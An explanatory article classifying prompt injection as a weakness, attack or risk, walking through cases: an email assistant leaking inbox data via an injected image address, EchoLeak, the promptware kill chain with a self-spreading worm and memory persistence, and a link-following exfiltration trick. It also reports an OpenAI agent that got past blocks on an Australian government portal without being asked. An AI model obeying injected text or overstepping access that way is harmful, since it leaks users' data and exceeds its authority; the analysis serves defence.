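# Is Prompt Injection a Cyber Attack? How Attacks That Work Through AI Systems Are Classified

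## What prompt injection is and what "AI cyber attack" can mean

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow instructions that conflict with those of the developer or user. A language model is a program that continues text one fragment at a time, and companies now build them into email clients, search engines and programming tools. Much of the text these products process comes from strangers. If that text contains an instruction, the model may carry it out with whatever access the product has.

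Security agencies, prosecutors, product-liability lawyers, people who maintain incident databases and companies that run bug bounty programs classify such an event differently. Some call it a cyber attack. Others see the injected text as only the means of delivering an attack, or see the event as misuse of an AI system or a sign of a defective product. They disagree partly about substance and partly because they use the same words for different things.

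### Several authors, one text

An AI application is ordinary software built around a model. Each time the model runs, the software assembles a prompt. The prompt starts with the developer's standing instructions for the job, called the system prompt, followed by the user's request and any outside material the request calls for, such as emails, a web page, a file or search results. The model receives all of this as one continuous text.

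The problem got its name in September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which he instructed GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French, but the passage contained an instruction to ignore the translation request and print a taunt. GPT-3 printed the taunt, even when Goodside's instruction warned that the passage might contain tricks. A day later, the programmer Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers were already selling products that worked the same way as Goodside's examples, placing a fixed instruction before the customer's text.

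Newer models get some help from role tags, which label each stretch of text by origin. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes tags that separate the system prompt, the user's messages, the model's own reasoning, its replies, and the output of tools such as a web search. The system prompt outranks the user's messages, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. Developers train models to follow this ranking, but no separate mechanism enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that this is because the model has no internal categories for "data" and "instruction" and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from everything that came before.

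To find out what models rely on in place of the tags, Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which tag surrounded a passage. Then they ran the classifier on a conversation in which they had put every line, including the model's own reasoning, inside user tags. In gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with public weights, the classifier assigned the lines that sounded like reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, so style had overridden the label. The same kind of measurement also predicted when attacks would succeed. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI system leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion about roles to 70% where it measured the most. A model can therefore mistake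 a sentence in a stranger's email for a request from the user if it sounds like one.

But models do not obey every instruction they come across. In one experiment by Ye and colleagues, plain injections on a web page succeeded against most models in 0 to 2% of attempts. Adding forged "reasoning" in the target model's own style raised the rate to between 56% and 70%. Vendors have also been training their models to resist. Willison's running log, *162 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, records a public challenge in which 6,000 emailed attempts failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It also records a test Anthropic commissioned, in which 720 injection attempts all failed against three newer Claude models running under the automatic approval system for the company's coding agent. Within weeks, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported a way past that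 system that worked about 80% of the time, though it relied on a booby-trapped file and arguably involved no injected instruction. Willison takes the progress seriously but still advises against any product in which a single successful injection could do irreversible damage. His advice seems right, because a cleverer attempt could still succeed after thousands have failed.

### Direct injection, indirect injection, jailbreaks and agents

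In direct prompt injection, the person using the AI system types the injected instructions. Willison's 2022 post describes an early case involving a recruitment company's Twitter bot that answered any mention of remote work. Within days of its release, people were tweeting commands that made the bot drop its original instructions and, in one instance, threaten the president.

Indirect injection is prompt injection in which someone who never uses the system places the text in material the system will read, such as an email or a web page. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on several products, including Bing's chatbot. Until then, researchers had assumed that the attacker was the user. In indirect injection, the attacker writes the text and an innocent user's AI system retrieves it. The paper lists many ways to deliver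 the text, including a page that a search will return, invisible writing on a page the user has open, an email, and an image. One of its cases is hard to classify as direct or indirect. A user copies a passage containing a hidden instruction from the attacker's website and pastes it into a chatbot. The user entered the text, as in direct injection, but the attacker wrote it and the user is the victim.

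The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) also distinguishes direct from indirect injection by what the attacker controls. Direct injection requires access to the system as its main user. Indirect injection requires only the ability to alter something the system will read, and in many cases the main user is the victim. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's screening software to approve the application. The applicant can do this without an account on that software.

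A jailbreak is a prompt, usually written by the user, that gets a model to produce content its developer has forbidden. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, distinguish it from prompt injection by its objective, which is to get past the system's safety rules rather than take over its task. Other sources don't separate the two as clearly. NIST treats the jailbreak as a type of direct attack but also lists jailbreaking among the techniques open to an indirect attacker. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it imitates a more privileged role. Although the two often occur together, the difference between typical cases matters for classification, because the user is usually the one who carries out a jailbreak but the victim of an indirect injection.

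An agent is an AI system that can write text and also take actions, such as sending email or running code. The software runs the model in a loop. The model's output names a function, the software calls it, and the result is added to the prompt for the next round. Each result is outside material that could contain an injection. An injection can also do more harm in an agent, since an injected chatbot may give a false summary, while an injected agent can email the summary to someone.

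### An email assistant that leaks

In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker uses an imaginary application that lets people chat with their inbox to illustrate most of what people argue about. Thacker hunts for bugs to earn bounties, which companies pay to outsiders who report flaws.

1. A stranger emails the user. Under a greeting, the message has a note for AI systems, asking that any summary of the inbox include an image. The image's address points to the stranger's server and has a blank at the end for the summary itself.
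2. Some time later the user asks the assistant to summarise the inbox. The application puts the stranger's email into the prompt along with all the others.
3. The model writes the summary and adds the image address, with private data from the user's other emails in the blank.
4. The application displays the reply. The user's browser comes to an image address and requests the image, as browsers do for any picture on a page.
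5. The request carries the whole address, so the private data land in the log of the stranger's server.

The user doesn't click anything, and the stranger doesn't log in, guess a password or run code on the user's machine. The browser makes the request, so the assistant itself sends nothing. In Thacker's version, the stranger asks for a login code, which could open another account. Real products have had flaws of this kind. Zhang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, which let attackers steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without a click from the victim and was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

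It is fairly easy to say who did what. The stranger wrote the instruction, intending to steal data. The user made an ordinary request. The model's maker supplied a model that does not reliably distinguish a stranger's words from its user's. The application's developer chose to give the model mail from strangers and to load images from any address the model produced. The browser worked as designed. Assigning responsibility is harder, because the stranger, the model's maker and the developer each did something without which the data would not have leaked.

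Thacker adds two variants. In one, the assistant can send email and mails the summary to the stranger. In the other, it can fetch web pages and puts the data into a web request. The stranger's message is nearly the same in all three cases, but the fixes differ. The developer can block outside images or ask the user before loading them, require approval for outgoing mail, or limit web requests to addresses the user has supplied. Anthropic had a similar limit for Claude but also let it follow links on pages it had already opened. According to Willison, Ayush Paul exploited this exception by building a site whose links ran through the alphabet and getting Claude to spell out the user's name by following them one letter at a time. Anthropic then removed the exception.

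### Four roles for the AI system

In the email case, the AI system is the route through which a third party harms the user. People also use "AI cyber attack" for cases where the system is the target, is the attacker's tool, or acts with no attacker behind it.

An AI system can be the target of an attack that aims to damage or steal it. An attacker might corrupt a model's training data, or query a model thousands of times to copy it. *Adversarial Machine Learning; NIST Publishes Work Laying Out Types of Threats*, a post by the law firm Baker Botts, uses "cyberattack" for techniques aimed at AI systems.

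When an AI system is used as a tool for an attack, its user is a criminal and it does what they ask. Zhang and colleagues describe models that tailor phishing emails to each recipient and help with malware. These emails lack the spelling mistakes and generic greetings that office workers learned to look out for. The victim may not own any AI product. This is misuse in the strict sense, meaning that the system's own user does harm with it, against the developer's intentions.

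The AI system can also be the actor. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent looking up public spending on medicine for an internal test got around the blocks on an Australian government statistics portal, though nobody had asked it to break in. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* both use "hacks" in their titles, and the Australian government responded by reviewing how it handles AI-related cyber incidents. Willison uses the tag "accidental-cyberattacks" for a similar episode, in which test agents at the UK's AI Security Institute targeted real organisations.

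In prompt injection, the AI system is mainly the route for an attack. It is also a target, because the attacker has to subvert the assistant before it can do any harm, and NIST's taxonomy covers prompt injection for that reason. Direct injection and jailbreaks are closer to misuse. A count of "AI cyber attacks" that combines all four roles is therefore little help in judging how common injection is or who should prevent it.

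### Weakness, vulnerability, attack, incident

A weakness is a type of flaw that can occur in many products. The non-profit MITRE lists weaknesses in a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). A vulnerability is a flaw in a particular product that an attacker can exploit, and it often has a CVE number, which identifies it in a public register. According to MITRE's *CWE Glossary*, a vulnerability results from a weakness, and exploiting it harms confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the email case, the obvious candidate for the weakness is the mixing of instructions with data. The vulnerability could be either that the assistant follows a stranger's instructions or that it loads images from anywhere, and much of the dispute over prompt injection is about which of these to call the vulnerability.

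Most standards define a security breach as a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. The U.S. Code's *§ 3552. Definitions*, which governs the information security of federal agencies, defines confidentiality as preserving authorised limits on access and disclosure, integrity as guarding against improper modification or destruction of information, and availability as timely and reliable access to it. The email leak clearly breaches confidentiality. It arguably also breaches integrity, because in NIST's classification an attacker violates integrity by making an AI system produce output that serves the attacker's ends. It does not affect availability. A jailbreak that yields a forbidden recipe doesn't fit comfortably into any of the three categories, and NIST added a further attacker goal, "misuse enablement", to cover such cases.

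An attack is something a person does or tries to do, but officials have not settled on one definition. NIST's *Cyber Attack* glossary entry gives four, from different government publications. A military one requires noticeable degradation, disruption or destruction, which a silent leak of email would not meet. Another covers any attempt to gain unauthorised access to information, which includes the stranger's email. A third covers only malicious activity. The European Union's financial-sector rules on digital resilience, which CIPedia's *Cyber Attack* quotes, also require malice, as well as a "threat actor". The stranger is malicious on any reading, so requiring malice matters much more in the Australian case, where access was unauthorised but a malicious party is hard to find.

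An incident is an event in which harm or a breach occurred or nearly occurred, as distinct from the flaw that allowed it. It doesn't require an attacker. The U.S. Code defines an incident as an occurrence that "actually or imminently" jeopardises one of the three properties without lawful authority, or that violates or imminently threatens to violate the law or a security or acceptable-use policy. Some of the definitions in NIST's *cyber incident* entry use "potentially" instead of "imminently". If the stranger's email arrives and the model ignores the note, that could already be an incident under the looser wording, but it probably isn't one under the statute unless the email itself broke a law or a policy.

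These labels affect repair, payment, reporting and prosecution. If the injection itself is the flaw, the repair is largely up to the model's maker, who can make successful injections rarer but cannot promise to end them. If the flaw is the loading of images, the application's developer can fix it by restricting which sites images can load from. On payment, Thacker complains that bounty programmes reject one of two reports as a duplicate because both mention "prompt injection", even though the bugs are different and need different fixes.

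A rule that requires organisations to report incidents would cover the leak but not a flaw that nobody has exploited. The timing of a report also matters. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI spotted the June break-in in August and told the government on 10 September, through a public mailbox for disclosures. The same government taskforce is considering whether anyone committed a crime. In the email case, a prosecutor would at least know whom to look for, though it is less clear which offence the sender committed.

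## The view that prompt injection is a cyber attack

People who call prompt injection a cyber attack apply the ordinary definitions of computer security, in which an adversary exploits a flaw in a product and compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability. In the email case, the adversary is the stranger, the flaw is that the assistant obeys the stranger's email, and the loss is of confidentiality.

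Plenty of undisputed attacks need no more than text sent to a system that accepts it from anyone. An SQL injection is text typed into a public form, much as the stranger's message was a few sentences of English sent to an address that accepts mail from anyone. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, script injection (the attacker's code runs inside a web page or other program) and command injection (it runs as an operating system command). The paper traces all four to the software's failure to keep instructions apart from data. If prompt injection has the same cause and can do the same damage, it is hard to see why writing the instruction in English should stop it from counting as a cyber attack.

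Under one of NIST's definitions, an attempt is enough to count as an attack, so the stranger's email would be an attack even if the model ignored it, much as a phishing email is still an attack when the spam filter catches it. But the view requires an adversary, and some texts that meet the definition of prompt injection come from people who can hardly be called adversaries.

### How security catalogues list it

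Security bodies already catalogue prompt injection, though they don't all list it as the same kind of thing.

MITRE added prompt injection to the CWE, its catalogue of weaknesses, on 19 November 2024 as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". Neutralising input means making it harmless before a program acts on it. MITRE's *CWE-1427* describes a product that builds prompts from outside data in a way that makes the model "fail to distinguish between user-supplied inputs and developer provided system directives". MITRE lists the entry under CWE-77, command injection, so it treats prompt injection as a new form of an old problem. The listed consequences affect confidentiality, integrity and availability, and range from a chatbot printing racial slurs to an attacker running code on the machine, depending on what the developer has connected to the model.

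In one of MITRE's examples of neutralising a prompt, a program takes the ID numbers of two weaknesses from the user and asks a chatbot to explain the difference between them. After the second number, an attacker adds an instruction to write a pirate poem about parrots, and the chatbot writes one. MITRE's fix is to reject any input that doesn't have the form of an ID number. This works because the program doesn't need free text. An email assistant has to read whatever people send, so its developer can't apply the same fix. In MITRE's second example, an assistant holds a secret token, and the fix is to add a rule to the system prompt against revealing it. This protection is much weaker, as Goodside's experiments with GPT-3 had already suggested in 2022. MITRE also gives the better advice of keeping secrets out of the prompt altogether.

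CWE-1427 suits direct injection better than indirect injection. Its main description contrasts the user's input with the developer's instructions, whereas in the email case a third party's text overrides the user's wishes. MITRE warns about untrusted external sources in the same entry, but it also advises people who assign CWE numbers that the root cause may be a different weakness if the prompt drew on third parties that the product should not have trusted, or if the real concern is jailbreaking. In November 2026, VulDB, an organisation that issues CVE numbers, classified a flaw in the open-source program DeepSeek-Reasonix under both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers accepting untrusted data along with trusted data.

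Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, CIRCL, listed 29 CVE records citing CWE-1427 by mid-November 2026 on its page for that MITRE catalogue entry, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. The newest record concerns REMS, a monitoring product with a chat assistant. Any logged-in user could get the assistant to reveal its system prompt by telling it to ignore its rules.

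The figure of 29 is rough. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page on the vulnerability aggregator vuln.today, counts 17. One of those concerns a Johnson Controls installer that can load an attacker's file instead of the genuine one, which has no obvious connection with language models. Some prompt injections are probably missing too, because people can file them under another number. *Prompt Injection*, an online comparison of security frameworks, matches the term with six CWE entries. One of them, CWE-1426, covers products that do not properly check what a model produces. It arguably describes the email assistant better, since the application displays an image from any address the model writes.

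The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance, ranks prompt injection first, as LLM01, in its top ten risks for applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) describes the items in the latest edition, from August 2026, as security risks, although earlier editions also called prompt injection a "vulnerability". The category covers more than attacks, since OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* includes users who set off unexpected behaviour by accident. It also counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection, whereas OWASP's older *LLM01* used "jailbreaking" as another name for direct injection.

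MITRE's other relevant catalogue, ATLAS, lists what attackers do to AI systems. It includes prompt injection as technique AML.T0051, which *Prompt Injection* places under the tactic "Execution", the point at which an attacker gets malicious instructions to run. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a variant called "Triggered" for injections set off by a later event or user action, such as the request for a summary in the email case. It also added a separate technique for using an agent's tools to send data out. Someone using ATLAS to describe the version of the email case in which the assistant mails the summary to the stranger would therefore record two techniques. NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, classifies prompt injection as an attack, under the identifier NISTAML.018.

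The CWE entry describes a weakness, the ATLAS entry a technique, the NIST entry an attack and the OWASP entry a risk. These descriptions are compatible, and together they are good evidence that security professionals regard prompt injection as a security problem. They are weaker evidence that every prompt injection is an attack, because a weakness exists whether or not anyone exploits it, and what OWASP describes can happen by accident.

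### Two flaws with CVE numbers

GitLab makes software that programmers use to store code and track their work. In GitLab, an "issue" is a page for discussing a bug or a task, and a private issue may describe an unfixed security hole. CVE-2024-3303 was a flaw that allowed an attacker to use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public vulnerability database, credits the researcher joaxcar with reporting the flaw through GitLab's bug bounty programme. GitLab reserved the CVE number in April 2024 and published the record on 13 February 2025. It fixed the flaw in versions 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2 and told customers to upgrade.

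The flaw scored 6.4 out of 10, or "medium", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual scale for severity. The score reflects a high impact on confidentiality and integrity and none on availability. It was not higher because the attacker needed an account, the victim had to do something, and the attack was complex to carry out. The US cybersecurity agency CISA entered "none" under exploitation, meaning that it knew of no attack and no public demonstration. CISA made that entry within hours of publication, so it does not show whether the flaw was exploited later.

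EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), which the security firm Aim Security published in June 2025, is closer to the email case. It targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a person's work documents and mail for material relevant to a question and adds what it finds to the prompt. As Brodt and colleagues describe it, the attacker sends an email written in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text that can also insert links and images. Copilot later retrieves the email by itself and places it in the same prompt as the user's private material. Data from that material then leaves the organisation.

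EchoLeak's score of 9.3 counts as "critical". The attacker needed only the victim's email address, and Copilot could reach far more than a single GitLab issue. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and said no customers had been affected. Brodt and colleagues, who cite Aim Security's advisory, name no victim either. A CVSS score measures how much harm an attack could do, so a flaw can score 9.3 without ever having been used in an attack. On the available evidence, researchers demonstrated a serious vulnerability, and nobody has shown that criminals used it.

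The two cases still support the cyber-attack view. In both, an outside researcher found a flaw in a named product, the flaw received a number and a severity score, and the vendor repaired it. Companies handle other security bugs the same way. It is less clear what the vendors repaired, since nobody has a model that can reliably tell instructions from data. Thacker's objection that the injection only delivers the attack starts from this limitation.

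### Prompts as malware

Brodt and colleagues, who include the security writer Bruce Schneier, go further, arguing that "prompt injection" has become too narrow a term for what attackers can now do. They say many of these attacks amount to a new kind of malware, which they call promptware. They define it as text, images or audio engineered to make a language model carry out malicious acts with the permissions of the application around it. They exclude attacks that exploit an ordinary memory bug in an AI product, because no prompt triggers those.

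Their framework adapts the "kill chain", a model that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published in 2011. It divides an intrusion into stages, so that defenders who miss the attacker at one stage can still stop the attack at the next. Promptware has seven:

1. Initial access: the attacker's text gets into the prompt. This is the prompt injection itself.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak gets the model to do things that its training or its system prompt forbids.
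3. Reconnaissance: the injected text has the model find out which files, tools and other agents it can reach.
4. Persistence: the text stays somewhere the model will read it again, such as a mailbox or the assistant's long-term memory.
5. Command and control: the model keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, applications or users.
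7. Actions on objective: the attacker gets what they came for, such as data, money or the ability to run code.

An attack can skip stages. A demonstration against Google Assistant went through five, beginning with a calendar invitation whose title contained the attacker's instructions. When the user asked about upcoming events, the title entered the prompt. The instructions changed the model's job to opening links, which Brodt and colleagues count as privilege escalation. The title also remained in the calendar, where the assistant could read it again. The model was instructed to wait until the user typed something like "thank you" and then open a Zoom link. Opening Zoom, a separate application, was lateral movement, and it resulted in a live video stream of the victim.

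Brodt and colleagues apply the stages to 36 cases dated between February 2023 and January 2026. They call the cases prominent but don't explain how they chose them, and most are demonstrations by researchers. Their count of cases with four or more stages varies. It is "at least twenty-one" in the abstract and fifteen in the introduction, but elsewhere in the paper fifteen is the count for 2025 and 2026 alone. Adding up their breakdown by period gives 22, as does counting the cases in their table. No case goes through more than five stages.

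None of the three cases from 2023 had at least four stages, compared with seven of twelve in 2024 (58%) and fifteen of 21 since then (71%). Brodt and colleagues see this as an evolution. But three cases are too few for a starting point, and the later increase could easily reflect which demonstrations caught their attention. Researchers also have a reason to go beyond the previous demonstration, because conferences don't reward them for repeating it.

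The count also depends on generous definitions. An email that sits in a mailbox until the assistant retrieves it qualifies as persistence, so nearly any injection by email includes that stage. Without this kind of persistence, five of the 22 cases, including EchoLeak, drop to three stages. "Privilege escalation" is also defined loosely. In ordinary security, it means gaining access the attacker didn't have before. Here, as Brodt and colleagues acknowledge, it means getting the model to do something it was already able to do but would otherwise not have done. For example, the email assistant could already read the whole inbox before the stranger's email arrived.

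Still, some of the cases behave like malware. Morris II, a worm that researchers demonstrated in March 2024, made email assistants copy its text into outgoing messages, which then infected the recipients' assistants. In another demonstration that year, a web page planted an instruction in ChatGPT's memory to check a public site for new orders at the start of every conversation. Calling these attacks "prompt injection" leaves out that the first spreads itself and the second lets the attacker keep sending orders. The word "malware" adds little, though, to the description of a plain leak like the one in the email case. The kill chain also leads to the sensible advice to assume that some injections will get in and to limit what they can do afterwards. Brodt and colleagues found that developers have concentrated on defences against the first two stages, with far fewer against the attacker's later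 control and spread and none against reconnaissance.

### Attempts in the wild and proven losses

Demonstrations show what attackers could do. To find out what people are actually trying, several teams have searched public web pages for injected instructions.

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that saves two to three billion web pages a month, for typical injection phrases such as "if you are an AI", and published the results in April 2026. Most of the hits were articles about prompt injection, so Google used its Gemini model to sort them by intent and had people check the results. Many of the genuine injections were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. A small number were attempts to steal data, and some were commands to delete all the files on the user's machine. Google thought the deletion commands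 were unlikely to work and found little sign that attackers were using the better methods researchers had published in 2025.

Google repeated the scan on several editions of the archive and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no totals with the figure, so the increase could be a handful of pages or thousands.

A larger academic study from the same month does give totals. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl and found injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. Including cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines, they confirmed 15,387 injections. Only 13 of these were attempts to obtain data, with nine targeting a system prompt and four targeting other secrets. The search relied on a list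 of 3,963 phrases, so it would have missed unusually worded instructions.

The rest of the collection makes it hard to call every prompt injection a cyber attack. About 4,100 of the texts were meant to protect personal information or copyrighted work from AI systems, and about 3,100 were meant to expose bots, for example by telling any AI that filled in a form to include a particular word. (A text could have more than one purpose.) Most injections in the Common Crawl sample came from the site's own operator. An operator who writes "do not train on this content" on their own page is giving instructions to software they didn't invite, and if the software complies, nobody's confidentiality, integrity or availability suffers. The largest group, about 8,500 texts, contained instructions for models to produce garbage such as random numbers. Khodayari and colleagues class these as offensive, but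 the main targets were crawlers and scrapers, and an operator might well call the same text self-defence. Anyone who holds the cyber-attack view therefore needs to consider what each text's author was trying to do, and to whom.

Most of these texts would have failed anyway. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing injections. Smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials when they received the page as plain text, and in 0.2% to 1.1% when the page kept some of its original structure.

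The security firm Forcepoint found more ambitious attempts in the same month as Google's report. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes one page with a complete PayPal transaction and step-by-step instructions for any agent able to make payments. Another tried to steer agents to a donation link on the payment service Stripe. A third text appeared on many sites and looked like a test of which AI systems would respond. Forcepoint found the same wording on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tooling. Neither Forcepoint nor Google found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. The PayPal page is clearly an attempted theft, but Help Net Security reports no case of an agent making a payment as a result.

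None of these searches could cover private email, which is how EchoLeak and the stranger's message arrive. Google's archive also leaves out most social media. Attackers who want a particular company's data have little reason to post their instructions on a public page.

Proven losses are harder to find. The clearest in the collection by Brodt and colleagues comes from a public game in which people paid to try to talk an AI agent called Freysa into handing over its prize money. Somebody succeeded in November 2024 and won $47,000 in cryptocurrency. They also mention aixbt, a trading agent that lost 55.5 ether in March 2025. According to a headline in their references, a hacker got into the agent's dashboard, which sounds like an ordinary break-in. A note on another reference connects hidden text in ChatGPT's search results with a theft of cryptocurrency, but their table lists only manipulated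 output for that case.

Later evidence supports the same conclusion. For its August 2026 list, OWASP's team collected 7,714 AI-related incidents from vulnerability databases and repositories of AI harms, according to Cyber Security News. The ranking gave about 75% of the weight to practitioners' votes and 25% to the incident data. Prompt injection came first overall, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would not have made the top ten on the incident data alone. In November, none of the 17 vulnerabilities that vuln.today lists under CWE-1427 was in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

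OWASP says companies work hard to stop injection, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". That may be right, but the count would look the same if few criminals had tried. Some successful attacks will also have gone unnoticed. In the email case, the user asks for a summary and gets one, perhaps with a broken image at the bottom, and has little reason to report anything.

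## The view that injection only delivers an attack

People who hold this view agree that the stranger in the email case attacked the user, but they dispute which flaw let the attack succeed. Thacker, who used to treat prompt injection as a vulnerability in its own right, argued in November 2025 that it is almost never the root cause. He thinks that around 95% of the time, the vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after reading the attacker's text, and the injection only delivers the attack.

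The 95% is his own estimate and isn't based on a count. He also knows the subject largely from hunting bug bounties, and hunters look for leaks and unauthorised actions because companies pay for those. They are less likely to notice an injection that only biases a product recommendation. The figure may be about right for bug reports but wrong for the full range of systems companies have built on language models.

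### One injection, three repairs

Thacker's argument rests on the three versions of the email case, in which the same injection sends the summary out through an image, an email or a web request.

A Content Security Policy, which lists the sites a page may load things from, blocks the image but not an outgoing email. Requiring the user to approve emails doesn't prevent an attack that uses the assistant's ability to fetch web pages. Thacker considers a complete ban on web requests the safest option and user approval the next best, though he says limiting the assistant to web addresses the user provides is becoming more common.

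A developer who received all three reports but fixed only the images would still have two leaks. Thacker's view is attractive in practice because none of these repairs depends on the model recognising the stranger's instruction. The data can stay in the inbox even if the model obeys the instruction completely. He also recommends telling the model in its system prompt to ignore instructions in outside content, but he expects attackers to get around any such rules and compares relying on them to "whack-a-mole".

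Even after repairs that block images, hold mail for approval and switch off web access, the stranger could still ask the assistant to leave the bank's fraud warning out of the summary. The user would read a slightly shorter summary and suspect nothing.

### The log reviewer

Thacker accepts that injection is sometimes a vulnerability by itself, and his example works like the missing fraud warning. A company uses an AI system to read its security logs and raise an alert when something looks like an intrusion. Attackers can often write to those logs because a log may record, for instance, the username someone types into a login form. If an attacker types an instruction to treat the surrounding entries as routine in place of a username, the AI may not raise an alert.

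In the email case, the stranger needed a model that obeyed and a route by which the data could leave, so the developer could stop the attack by closing the route. An attacker who wants the log reviewer to raise no alert doesn't need to get any data out. The harm is the wrong answer itself, and software outside the model can't block a wrong answer without knowing the right one. Thacker says the only solution would be for a person to review every alert, which would defeat the purpose of the product. Even that wouldn't be enough, because the dangerous entry produces no alert, so the person would have to read the logs.

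The company could keep its older, rule-based alarms running beside the AI to catch some of what it misses. That would limit the damage, but it wouldn't fix the AI reviewer. The developer can also adjust the system prompt, filter the input, use a model better trained against injection, and accept the remaining risk.

The exception covers any application in which an unsupervised AI system makes important decisions based on other people's text. One example is the recruiter's screening software David C describes, which a job applicant can instruct through a CV. If companies hand more such decisions to AI systems, the exception will cover more cases, which will lower Thacker's 95% figure even if attackers learn nothing new.

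### Miessler's reply

On 25 November, the security writer Miessler (2025) answered his friend Thacker in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* He begins by fairly stating the view he rejects, which compares prompt injection to a hose carrying poisoned water into a garden. On that view, the hose only delivers the poison, and the vulnerability is the plants' susceptibility to it.

Miessler draws a comparison with the Pope, who has to walk through crowds within reach of thousands of people. An attacker might use a gun or poison, but anyone planning the Pope's protection would still count his closeness to the crowd as a vulnerability, even knowing he won't give it up. By the same reasoning, an application that has to read human language is vulnerable to instructions in that language, even if its developer accepts the risk. Miessler also points out that nobody hesitates to call SQL injection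 a vulnerability.

One objection is that being close to crowds is part of a pope's job, and that the vulnerability would be poor screening or a lack of bulletproof glass. Miessler replies that people who think this way stop asking whether the Pope has to be in the crowd at all, when he could appear as a hologram or send a double. Likewise, developers who accept the confusion of instructions with data as unavoidable will stop looking for designs that avoid it. He suggests exploring signed instructions or separation in hardware, though he doesn't claim that either would work.

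The two friends agree on most of the facts. Both believe that models cannot reliably tell instructions from data and that this won't change soon. Miessler reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him a solution would need a fundamental advance in computer science. Miessler also concedes that a bounty report should demonstrate a particular attack and its effect, which is very close to what Thacker wants from bounty programmes. His reason is that these programmes exist to get specific problems fixed, while a company's own security engineers have to consider its total risk.

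The remaining disagreement is largely about the word "vulnerability", and MITRE's distinction between a weakness and a vulnerability resolves much of it. Miessler is mostly describing the weakness, CWE-1427, while Thacker is describing the vulnerability in a particular email assistant. The distinction is harder to apply to the log reviewer, but Thacker agrees with Miessler about that case.

The term "root cause" is more problematic. A model that ignored the stranger would stop all three leaks, which is normally what people mean by removing a root cause. Thacker's use of the term makes sense only if it means the deepest cause that the developer can remove today. It is sensible for a developer to look for that cause, but this definition makes the classification depend on the state of the art. If somebody solved prompt injection next year, the root cause of the same leak would change from the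 application to the model.

Their one factual disagreement is over whether calling injection a background condition will discourage people from looking for better designs. Miessler predicts that it will, but he offers no evidence, and companies have kept training their models to resist injection while the argument over its name went on. Thacker himself recommends such training for the log reviewer. The prediction is more plausible for a company that builds a product on a model it bought, because that company may well decide that someone else is responsible for dealing with injection.

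### What bounty programmes pay for

Companies that run bug bounties have to apply some version of this distinction to every report about an AI product. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which once covered its AI products, distinguish a vulnerability, which is a loophole that requires a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent in a useful feature and calls for protections against large-scale exploitation. By those definitions, the image loading would be a vulnerability, while the model's tendency to follow instructions in an email looks more like an abuse risk. Google moved its AI issues to a separate reward programme in October 2025, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* describes. One panel now considers each report for both abuse and security rewards and pays whichever is higher.

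Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all exclude ordinary jailbreaks and offensive output from their main bounties. Google asks people to report them through a button in the product. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the company doesn't think a reward programme is suited to content problems. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* directs such reports to a category called "AI derived harm". OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public safety bounty but occasionally runs private campaigns on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. Anthropic's security bounty covers flaws in infrastructure and code, and its rules give a separate email address for reports of jailbreaks and offensive output.

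A company may exclude a problem from its security bounty and still consider it serious. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that gets detailed answers to a wide range of harmful questions about biology. The advertised maximum is lower, at $30,000, in both Google's AI programme and Microsoft's Copilot programme.

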